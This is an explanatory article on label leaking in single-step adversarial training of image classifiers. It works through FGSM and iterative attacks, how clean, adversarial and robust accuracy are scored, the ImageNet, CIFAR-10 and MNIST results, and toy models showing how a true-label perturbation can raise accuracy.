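# Label leaking in adversarial training with single-step examples built from true labels

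## What is single-step adversarial training, and how is it scored?

Label leaking is a side effect of one way of training image classifiers to withstand tampered images. The tampering procedure uses the correct answer for each image, the answer becomes readable from the tampered pixels, and the classifier then scores well because of the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, named the effect after one of their classifiers turned out to be more accurate on attacked photographs than on untouched ones. (The "label leakage" of privacy research, where an outsider recovers private labels, is a different thing.)

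An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$ on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a number for how wrong the classifier is on an image whose true class is $y$, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

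Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system err. Kurakin and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any image produced by a procedure meant to approximate the worst case. This matters for scoring because an image still counts as adversarial when the model classifies it correctly.

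The attacker has to leave the picture recognisable, so researchers set a perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 16 is about 6% of the range. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept epsilon to 16 or less in their main experiments because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. Some papers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 16/255.

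### The attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient. Write $g$ for $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, a list with one slope per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. Backpropagation, the routine that already supplies gradients for the weights, supplies this one too. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the first-order approximation of the loss is

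$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every $\delta_i$ stays between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. Each term involves only its own pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where the slope is positive the best move is $+\epsilon$, where it is negative the best move is $-\epsilon$, and either way the term adds $\epsilon |g_i|$. Hence

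$$\delta^* = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the loss has slopes of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005 with respect to them, and the per-pixel budget is 4. The perturbation is then (+4, −4, +4), and the predicted rise in the loss is 4 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005) = 0.14. The third value affects the loss least but still moves by the full 4, because the budget applies to each value separately.

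Real images have many more terms in the sum. Inception v3, the network in both of the 2016 papers, takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. With an average slope of only 0.00001, a budget of 2 gives a predicted rise of about 5.4, which would divide the probability of the true class by more than 200. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, $\lVert g \rVert_1$ grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times the pixels would double the predicted rise.

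The reliability of the prediction depends on the model. For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation in the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise a model's error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Deep networks are not linear over such distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, and tends to cross them more densely than a path in a random direction. Results on ImageNet, the large photograph collection that Kurakin and colleagues used, are cruder evidence of this nonlinearity. If the loss kept rising linearly, accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows. In the physical-world experiments, a budget of 2 halved the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3,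 but accuracy then stayed roughly level until the budget reached 32.

Nothing in the derivation forces the attacker to put the true label in the place of $y$. Kurakin and colleagues compared several choices, and these four attacks matter most for label leaking:

| Attack | Attacked image | Gradients per image at $\epsilon = 16$ | Uses the true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true}))$ | 1 | Yes |
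| Predicted-label FGSM | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{pred}))$ | 1 | No |
| Least-likely-class step | $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL}))$ | 1 | No |
| Basic iterative attack | $x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y_{true})))$, from $x_0 = x$ | 20 | Yes |

Predicted-label FGSM uses $y_{pred}$, the class with the highest predicted probability on the clean image. When the model classifies that image correctly, $y_{pred}$ equals $y_{true}$, so the attack differs from FGSM only on images the model misclassifies. The least-likely-class step ("step l.l." in the 2016 paper) uses $y_{LL}$, the class with the lowest probability. Its formula has a minus sign because the attack lowers the loss for $y_{LL}$ to make that class more probable.

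The basic iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every small step. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 5 steps at $\epsilon = 4$, 10 at $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 at $\epsilon = 16$. "Clip" moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD) and started it from random points within $\epsilon$ of the original image. This version became the standard iterative attack. An iterative attack can also target the least likely class, which does not require the true label.

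### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is training on attacked images that the procedure generates afresh from the model's current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum, with $\theta$ for the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker could cause on one image. Single-step adversarial training replaces it with the loss after one gradient step. How well this works depends on whether that step stays close to the worst case as the network's weights adapt to it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and on their FGSM versions. On MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, this cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

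Kurakin and colleagues took the method to ImageNet with the following loop:

1. Take a batch of 32 images.
2. Attack 16 of them, using the network as it stands at that moment and a separately drawn epsilon for each image.
3. Put the attacked versions in place of their originals, and leave the other 16 images clean.
4. Update the weights on the mixed batch, then start again.

With $m = 32$ images in the batch, $k = 16$ of them attacked, and a weight $\lambda = 0.3$ on the attacked ones, the loss is

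$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m - k) + \lambda k} \Big( \sum_{\text{clean}} J(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{attacked}} J(x_i^{adv}, y_i) \Big)$$

The denominator is 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so attacked images carry 23% of the weight although they make up half of the batch. The loss always uses the true label, whichever label the attack used.

Epsilon varies because a network trained on a single value became robust only to that value. Kurakin and colleagues drew it from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 8, restricted to the range from 0 to 16, so about seven in ten draws fall below 8. They also found it important to mix clean and attacked images within each batch, because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs using statistics from the whole batch. Training ran for around 150,000 iterations on fifty machines, each processing 32 images at a time. The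 first 10,000 iterations used only clean images.

At that scale, the compute needed for the attack matters a great deal. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) counts one pass through the data with FGSM training as equivalent to two ordinary passes, since each image needs one gradient for its pixels and another for the weights. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a factor of K + 1 for a PGD attack of K steps, so 20 steps would take 21 times the compute of ordinary training. Attacking only half of each batch, as Kurakin and colleagues did, lowers the factors to 11 for 20-step PGD and 1.5 for FGSM. Even then, the FGSM experiment would be long, and few groups would have the compute to repeat the PGD one.

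They also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation, the network did not become robust, and they could not prevent a significant drop in accuracy on clean images. Single-step attacks also seemed to be the more pressing threat from an attacker with no access to the model. At a budget of 16, FGSM images that fooled one network also fooled another 47% to 59% of the time, compared with 9% to 15% for images from the iterative least-likely-class attack.

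### Three accuracies

It is easy to slide from "accurate under this attack" to "robust". Three quantities need separate names:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly.
- **Adversarial accuracy** is the share of attacked test images that it classifies correctly under one named attack.
- **Robust accuracy** is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including none.

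Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class, $a(x_i)$ the image that attack $a$ makes from test image $x_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ a function equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ test images,

$$A_{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad A_{adv}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

$$A_{rob} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \; \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

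Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Each term of $A_{rob}$ is a minimum over all perturbations within the budget, including the zero perturbation, $\delta = 0$, so it is at most the matching term of $A_{clean}$. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, because the attack's perturbation is within the budget too.

Adversarial accuracy, by contrast, can be higher than clean accuracy. The difference between them is the share of images that the attack turns from wrong to right, minus the share that it turns from right to wrong. Suppose a model classifies 760 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it get 60 of those wrong but accidentally makes it get 160 of the others right. Adversarial accuracy is 86%, ten points above clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is at most 70%, because the model got only 700 images right both with and without the attack. Carlini and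 colleagues recommend this kind of image-by-image count over a comparison of averages, with a model getting credit for an image only if it classifies that image correctly under every attack tried.

Kurakin and colleagues scored some of their models by the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy, and remarked that a successful attack should never push the ratio above 1, since that would mean the attack had raised accuracy. For FGSM, the linear approximation predicts a change in loss of $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, which is never negative, so if the loss falls after an FGSM step, the approximation has failed at that image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) documents training images whose loss fell under a single-step attack meant to raise it, and calls them abnormal adversarial examples.

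Researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, because the set of allowed perturbations is too big to search. They report adversarial accuracy instead, which gives an upper estimate that is sometimes far too high. After training on least-likely-class steps, Inception v3 scored 73.9% against that same step at a budget of 16. A network trained in the same way scored 1.5% against the iterative version of the attack. Adversarial accuracy overstates robust accuracy under gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop pointing to harmful perturbations that still exist, so attacks that follow the gradients fail. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that single-step attacks failed in this way on networks that had trained against them.

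## What did the experiments that found label leaking show?

Kurakin and colleagues presented their result at ICLR 2017, a machine learning conference. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet twice, for 150,000 steps each time, once on FGSM images and once on images from the least-likely-class step. They then tested each network with the same attack it had trained on, using 50,000 validation photographs that were not in the training set. The share of photographs that each network classified correctly was as follows:

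| Attack in training and testing | Clean | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step (does not) | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

(Both networks had an initial learning rate of 0.0225, half the paper's usual value. That may be why the least-likely-class figures are slightly lower than the 73.9% that the paper reports elsewhere.)

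The least-likely-class network loses between 3.9 and 5.3 points of accuracy under attack, as expected of a partly successful defence. The FGSM network gains between 9.6 and 12.1 points. FGSM leaves an ordinary Inception v3 with an accuracy of only 31% to 37%, so adversarial training made the attack raise accuracy instead of lowering it.

Better object recognition is a poor explanation for the gain. An ordinary Inception v3 in the same paper reached 78.4% on clean photographs, and the FGSM network scored slightly below that on clean photographs but ten points above it on attacked ones. Chance in the choice of test photographs doesn't explain the gain either, because with 50,000 images the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points for the clean score and 0.3 for the attacked one. Those margins don't cover variation between training runs, but an FGSM-trained network in the paper's appendix, scored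 after 90,000 steps, also did about ten points better on attacked photographs than on clean ones.

### How many errors did the attack correct?

The percentages convert easily into photographs. On clean images the FGSM network was right 38,300 times and wrong 11,700 times. Under attack it did better at every budget:

| Budget | Correct under FGSM | Gain over clean | Smallest possible share of clean errors corrected |
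|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43,100 | 4,800 | 41% |
| 4 | 43,800 | 5,500 | 47% |
| 8 | 44,350 | 6,050 | 52% |
| 16 | 43,500 | 5,200 | 44% |

The last column is a minimum because the attack may also have broken some correct answers. Let $u$ be the number of images that go from wrong to right under attack, and $v$ the number that go from right to wrong. At a budget of 8,

$$u - v = 44{,}350 - 38{,}300 = 6{,}050$$

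Since $v$ cannot be negative, $u$ is at least 6,050, or 52% of the 11,700 clean errors. The network made 5,650 errors under attack. If it had classified all of those images correctly before the attack, $v$ would be 5,650 and $u$ would reach its upper limit of 11,700, meaning that FGSM had corrected every clean error. Averages alone cannot narrow this range.

Even the minimum of 6,000 photographs is odd, because FGSM tries to make the true class less probable and so should not correct the network's mistakes. The true class could still become the top prediction if its leading rival lost even more probability, but it is hard to believe that this happened by accident on that many photographs. It seems much more likely that the probability of the true class rose.

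### What counts as a leaked label?

The excess over clean accuracy is how Kurakin and colleagues noticed the effect, but their definition of a leaked label does not mention clean accuracy. It compares two attacks on the same image. A label has leaked if the model classifies the image correctly when the attack used the true label, and misclassifies it when the attack did not. Write $a_{true}$ for the attack that uses the label and $a_{free}$ for the one that does not. The label of image $x$ has leaked when

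$$f(a_{true}(x)) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(a_{free}(x)) \neq y$$

Suppose $L$ images out of $n$ meet this condition, and $R$ images show the reverse pattern, wrong when the attack used the label and right when it did not. Images that come out the same way under both attacks cancel, so

$$A_{adv}(a_{true}) - A_{adv}(a_{free}) = \frac{L - R}{n}$$

Subtracting one adversarial accuracy from the other therefore gives a minimum share of leaked labels, if both scores come from the same network at the same budget. The ImageNet comparison doesn't meet that condition because it has no label-free test of the FGSM network. The figure of 6,050 images is a minimum count of corrected errors, and the published averages don't show how many of those images meet the definition of a leaked label.

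The count also depends on the choice of comparison attack, $a_{free}$. Predicted-label FGSM differs from FGSM only on images the network misclassifies before any perturbation, so with this comparison at most 11,700 labels could count as leaked for the ImageNet network. The least-likely-class step usually changes the image differently from FGSM, so with it a label can count as leaked even if the network classified the clean image correctly.

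A later paper, *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018), uses the term differently, to mean higher accuracy at larger perturbations than at smaller ones in networks that have had adversarial training. The FGSM network fits that definition, as its accuracy rises from 86.2% to 88.7% between budgets of 2 and 8. But the accuracy of the least-likely-class network also rises, from 72.8% to 73.4%, and Kurakin and colleagues presented that network as their example of no label leaking. Their ordinary Inception v3, which had no adversarial training, also improved from 27.2% to 29.5% under the least-likely-class step as the budget grew from 8 to 16. A rise with the budget is therefore weak evidence that the true label has leaked, although in an appendix Kurakin and colleagues attribute some such rises to label leaking.

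### What made the effect go away?

Kurakin and colleagues report that other one-step attacks that use the true label also produced label leaking, but less strongly. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label and with iterative attacks. The researchers believed that a one-step attack changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the change, whereas the output of an iterative attack is presumably more varied.

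The evidence is stronger for label-free attacks, which the main comparison tested with the least-likely-class network, than for iterative attacks. The paper gives no accuracies for a network trained on iterative attacks, having found that such training did not produce robustness. The nearest evidence is a test of a network trained on the least-likely-class step. The basic iterative attack, which uses the true label at every step, cut that network's accuracy from 77.4% on clean images to 30.0% at a budget of 2 and 23.2% at a budget of 16. An ordinary network scored 31.4% and 25.9%, so the adversarial training had not helped. Clearly an attack can use the true label without revealing it to the network. But this network had never trained on an attack that used the true label, so the test doesn't show whether it would have learned to exploit a true-label iterative attack.

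The paper's advice is to stop using FGSM, or any other attack defined by the true label, to evaluate robustness. Kurakin and colleagues recommend one-step attacks that do not access the label directly, and they suggest two ways to build one:

- Use the predicted label, as in predicted-label FGSM.
- Push the model's whole list of class probabilities as far as possible from the list it gave for the clean image, a method they take from Takeru Miyato and colleagues. This needs no label of any kind.

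This advice fixes the leak but not a larger problem, which is that a one-step attack can still be far too weak even if it doesn't use the true label. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class attack. Someone who followed the advice in 2017 would have reported about 73% instead of 88.7% for a network with almost no robust accuracy.

### The missing half of the comparison

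The ImageNet comparison changes the training attack and the test attack together, which limits how well it supports the remedy. It covers only two of the four possible pairings, FGSM with FGSM and least-likely-class with least-likely-class, so it cannot show whether the excess depends on having the true label in training, in testing, or in both. The two attacks also differ in more than their use of the label, since FGSM moves away from one class and the least-likely-class step moves towards another. Predicted-label FGSM would have been a closer control.

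One of the missing pairings appears in a study of a smaller dataset. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They followed the recipe of Kurakin and colleagues closely. The training attack was the least-likely-class step, so the true label played no part in generating the training images. Then they tested the network with both attacks:

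| Test | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class step | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| FGSM | 86.0% | 95.2% |

Clean accuracy was 92.3%, and accuracy on FGSM images with a budget of 16 was 2.9 points higher, even though the network had never trained on FGSM images. On CIFAR-10 at least, keeping the true label out of the training attack did not prevent accuracy on FGSM images from exceeding clean accuracy.

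These figures also meet the conditions for counting leaked labels, because each comparison uses one network and one budget. At a budget of 16, the two attacks differ by 4.5 points, so at least 450 of the 10,000 test images had leaked labels under the definition of Kurakin and colleagues. At a budget of 2, the difference is negative, so it gives no useful minimum.

The same network scored 95.2% against the attack at a budget of 16, which overstates its robustness. Every perturbation of size 2 is also allowed at a budget of 16, so the network's robust accuracy at 16 cannot be higher than the 86.0% it scored at 2. An iterative version of FGSM at a budget of 4 lowers this upper limit to 9.2%.

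### Why did nobody notice it on MNIST?

Kurakin and colleagues described label leaking two years after FGSM training was introduced. They re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. It leaked the most labels, 79 in a test set of 10,000, at a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

Leaks on that scale were very hard to see. The 2014 classifier misread about 78 of 10,000 clean digits, averaged over five training runs. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.25, it misread 1,790, or 17.9%. Another 79 errors would have raised that rate to about 18.7%, and neither figure would have seemed strange. Kurakin and colleagues checked seven budgets between 0.05 and 0.5 and found more errors on attacked digits than on clean ones at every budget, so a researcher who compared only the two averages would have had no reason to suspect a leak.

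Kurakin and colleagues do not name the label-free attack they used for this recount. Predicted-label FGSM seems unlikely, because only clean errors can leak under that attack. The five training runs made between 77 and 83 clean errors each, so practically all of them would have had to leak.

The arithmetic of the excess explains why MNIST hid the effect and ImageNet exposed it. Let $e$ be the clean error rate, $c$ the share of clean errors that the attack corrects, and $d$ the share of correct answers that it breaks. Then

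$$A_{adv} - A_{clean} = c\,e - d\,(1 - e)$$

This is positive only when $c/d$ is greater than $(1 - e)/e$. When the clean error rate is small, there are few errors to correct and many correct answers to break, so the attack must correct errors at a far higher rate than it breaks correct answers. On MNIST, where $e$ is 0.78%, the ratio must exceed 127, so even an attack that corrected every clean error would lower accuracy if it broke more than 0.8% of the correct answers. On ImageNet the ratio must exceed only 3.3, so an attack that corrected every error could break up to 30% of the correct answers without lowering accuracy.

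CIFAR-10 lies between the two. An informal, undated blog post, *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, describes an attempt to reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a 110-layer ResNet on FGSM images. The writer replaced half of each batch with attacked images, drew the budgets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12, discarded the negative draws, and tested at a budget of 6. The network scored 92.12% on clean images and 94.81% on attacked ones. On 10,000 test images, that is 269 more correct classifications, so the attack corrected at least 34% of the 788 clean errors. The post reports only one result at one budget, after what the writer calls careful tuning of the learning rate and momentum, and doesn't compare it with a label-free attack. It shows that accuracy can be higher on attacked images than on clean ones for CIFAR-10, but it is a poor guide to the usual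 size of the gap. Still, the gap is close to the one Na and colleagues found with a different training attack.

| Dataset and source | Test budget | Clean error | Ratio $c/d$ needed for an excess | Change in accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues | 8 | 23.4% | 3.3 | +12.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* | 6 | 7.9% | 11.7 | +2.7 points |
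| CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues | 16 | 7.7% | 12 | +2.9 points |
| MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 (0 to 1 scale) | 0.8% | 127 | −17.1 points |
| MNIST, Na and colleagues | 0.3 (0 to 1 scale) | 0.4% | 249 | −5.1 points |

The order is what the formula would suggest, but these experiments also differ in network, budget and training attack, so the table alone is not strong evidence that difficulty is the cause. The ImageNet experiment allows a better-controlled comparison because Kurakin and colleagues also reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes. This makes the task easier without changing the network, the photographs or the attack. The FGSM network's top-5 accuracy was 93.2% on clean images and 96.9% at a budget of 8, so the excess of adversarial over clean accuracy shrinks from 12.1 points to 3.7.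 Yet the attack still corrected at least 54% of the clean errors, almost the same proportion as before, so the excess is smaller mostly because there were fewer errors to correct.

Leaked labels, as Kurakin and colleagues define them, can occur on easy tasks, since their recount found 79 of them on one of the easiest datasets in the field. The blog post's conclusion that label leaking occurs only when the original task is very hard is therefore wrong under that definition, though it is a reasonable account of when attacked accuracy exceeds clean accuracy.

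## How can a perturbation reveal the label to the model?

At a budget of 8, FGSM corrected at least 6,050 of the ImageNet network's mistakes. If the label was responsible, the perturbation must have varied with the true label, and the network must have responded to that variation by making the true class more probable. The gradient formula explains why the perturbation varies, but the network's response is harder to explain because FGSM's step is meant to make the true class less probable.

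### Where the label enters the gradient

A classifier of the usual kind computes a score $z_k(x)$ for each class, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is therefore

$$J = -\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla J = \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$$

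The sum over $k$ is the same whatever the true label is. The label enters only through the last term, which subtracts the gradient of one score. Grouping the terms by class gives each $\nabla z_k$ a coefficient of $p_k$, or $p_k - 1$ for the true class. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| True label | Coefficient of $\nabla z_A$ | Coefficient of $\nabla z_B$ | Coefficient of $\nabla z_C$ |
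|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

The true class always has the only negative coefficient. If the network assigns 99.9% probability to the right answer, all the coefficients are tiny. But FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and still moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, so the label affects the pixels as much on an easy image as on a hard one.

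For a given image and set of weights, FGSM can produce at most one output per class, so at most 1,000 on ImageNet. Someone with the clean image and the weights could compute all of these outputs, find the one that matches the adversarial example, and usually recover the label. The network receives only the sum of the image and the perturbation, so it can recognise these outputs only if the perturbations for a class have something in common across many images.

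### What an attack can add to an image

Write $X$ for the clean image, $Y$ for its true label and $X'$ for the attacked image. Suppose the attack uses only the image, the network's weights and perhaps some random numbers. Then $X'$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, and a standard result, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(Y; X') \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The weights do come from labelled training images, but they are fixed before the test image arrives and contain nothing about that image's own label. Predicted-label FGSM and the least-likely-class step both fall under this limit. FGSM doesn't, because its output also depends on $Y$ directly.

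Suppose, as an extreme case, that every image is the same grey square, with half labelled +1 and half −1. No classifier can expect to beat 50% on them. If an attacker darkens the squares labelled +1 and lightens the others, a classifier that assigns +1 to dark squares and −1 to light ones will score 100%. An attacker without the labels could only treat all squares alike or vary them at random, so classifiers still couldn't expect to beat 50%.

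The inequality limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Real networks do not use all the information in a photograph, so a change made without using the label can still happen to help one, as sharpening a blurred picture might. Higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones therefore does not by itself prove a leak, which is a good reason for Kurakin and colleagues to define leaked labels by comparing two attacks.

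### Why a linear model cannot profit

Logistic regression with labels +1 and −1 has a single score, $z = w \cdot x + b$, and predicts its sign. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$, with gradient

$$\nabla J = -\frac{y}{1 + e^{yz}}\, w$$

The fraction multiplying $w$ has the sign of $-y$, so the FGSM perturbation is

$$\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Only two perturbations exist, one for each label, and they are the same for every image. A plainer signal is hard to imagine, but the model cannot use it. Its margin, $yz$, is positive when the prediction is right, and after the attack it becomes

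$$y\,\big(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b\big) = yz - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Every margin falls by the same amount, so FGSM cannot correct a single mistake.

The label can still be recovered after an attack fools the classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their classifier of 3s and 7s, its error rose to 99%. Because there were only two classes, reversing every answer would have given the correct label 99% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier was right on clean digits.

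Adversarial training can't produce this reversal in a linear model because it computes each attack from the current weights. If training replaced $w$ with $-w$, the perturbation would change sign too, and the margin would again fall by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The perturbation could increase the margin only for a linear model whose weights differ from those used to generate the attack.

Linear models with more than two classes are nearly as limited. Their loss is a convex function of the pixels, so it lies above its tangent and rises by at least FGSM's linear estimate. The true class always loses probability, but it can occasionally become the model's prediction because its main rival loses more. For example, a model with one input variable might assign probabilities of 0.40 to the true class, 0.45 to its rival and 0.15 to a third class. Suppose that, relative to the true class's score,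 the rival's score falls by 1 and the third class's rises by 5 for each unit increase in the input. An FGSM step of 0.15 then changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, which makes the model's prediction correct. Predicted-label FGSM takes the same step here, so no label has leaked.

### Why the loss has to bend

Let $\varphi(r)$ be the loss after a step of size $r$ in the FGSM direction, and $g$ the gradient at the clean image. The slope of $\varphi$ at $r = 0$ is $\lVert g \rVert_1$. If $R$ is the error of the linear approximation,

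$$\varphi(\epsilon) - \varphi(0) = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + R$$

The loss falls only if $R$ is below $-\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, which means the approximation's error is larger than the rise it predicted. If the predicted rise for FGSM is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2, the error $R$ is −0.7.

With two classes, an attack that corrects a mistake must lower the loss, because a wrong answer has a loss above $\log 2$ and a right one has a loss below it. FGSM can therefore raise accuracy above the clean figure only if the loss curves downwards. With more classes, an attack can correct a mistake without lowering the loss, as the three-class example shows, though this is probably rare.

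This argument also implies a weakness in any network that benefits from the attack. If the slope starts above zero and the loss still ends below its starting value, the loss must have peaked in between. A smaller step in the same direction would have raised the loss, although perhaps not by enough to change the prediction. The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* plots such a curve for its CIFAR-10 network. The loss on validation images rises with epsilon, peaks, and falls below the clean loss by the test budget of 6. The curve's shape matches the argument, although it doesn't show what happened on individual images.

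The bend probably develops during training. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most two-layer networks with random weights are almost linear over large regions, which is why one gradient step is enough to fool them. The proof does not cover trained networks or extremely wide ones. If deeper networks also start out this way, FGSM should fool them at first, and bending the loss would then improve the adversarial training objective.

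### A two-input model that leaks labels

A model with two inputs is enough to produce the whole effect. Let

$$z = s + t - 500\,t^3$$

with a prediction of +1 when $z$ is positive and −1 otherwise. The input $s$ stands for the visible object, and $t$ for a pattern that clean images never contain, so $t = 0$ on all clean data. The budget is 0.1 for each input.

At $t = 0$ the score rises equally fast with $s$ and $t$, so FGSM moves both by $-0.1y$. The linear terms lower the margin by 0.2, as predicted, but the cubic term raises it by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3. Two images with the true label +1 show the consequences:

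| Clean image | Test | $s$ | $t$ | $z$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = -0.2$ | None | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Wrong |
| | FGSM | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Right |
| | Predicted-label FGSM | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| $s = 0.11$ | None | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | Right |
| | FGSM | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.41 | Right |
| | Many small steps | 0.01 | −0.026 | −0.007 | Wrong |

The model misclassifies the image at $s = -0.2$ but classifies it correctly after true-label FGSM perturbs it. Predicted-label FGSM uses the model's wrong prediction, −1, so it moves both inputs in the opposite direction and the model still misclassifies the image. This difference in results meets Kurakin and colleagues' definition of a leaked label.

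The image at $s = 0.11$ seems robust because FGSM raises its score. But an iterative attack stops lowering $t$ at about −0.026, where the slope, $1 - 1500t^2$, reaches zero. There, the cubic term offsets only part of the linear term's decrease, and the model misclassifies the image.

Even the small steps miss the worst perturbation, which lies in the opposite direction. At $s = 0.01$ and $t = +0.1$, the score is −0.39. An attack that starts from the clean image never reaches it, because raising $t$ lowers the loss at first. The random starting points that Mądry and colleagues added to the iterative attack would help. If $t$ starts at a uniformly random value within the budget, 37% of starts lie beyond the hump at +0.026, and small steps from there lead to +0.1.

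To turn this into accuracies, suppose the clean margins in a test set are spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.6:

| Test | Clean margin needed for a right answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Above 0 | 60% |
| FGSM | Above −0.3 | 90% |
| Predicted-label FGSM | Above 0 | 60% |
| Small steps from the clean image | Above 0.117 | 48% |
| Every perturbation in the budget | Above 0.5 | 10% |

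The model's accuracy on FGSM examples is 30 points higher than its accuracy on clean images and nine times its robust accuracy. The perturbation leaks the label of every image with a clean margin between −0.3 and 0.

The model also shows why training would favour the leak. If we replace 500 with an adjustable weight $c$, then $c$ has no effect on clean images, where $t = 0$. On FGSM images it adds $0.001c$ to every margin, and the direction of the attack doesn't change, because the cubic term is flat at $t = 0$. Training on both would keep raising $c$, and once $c$ passed 200 the attack would help the model.

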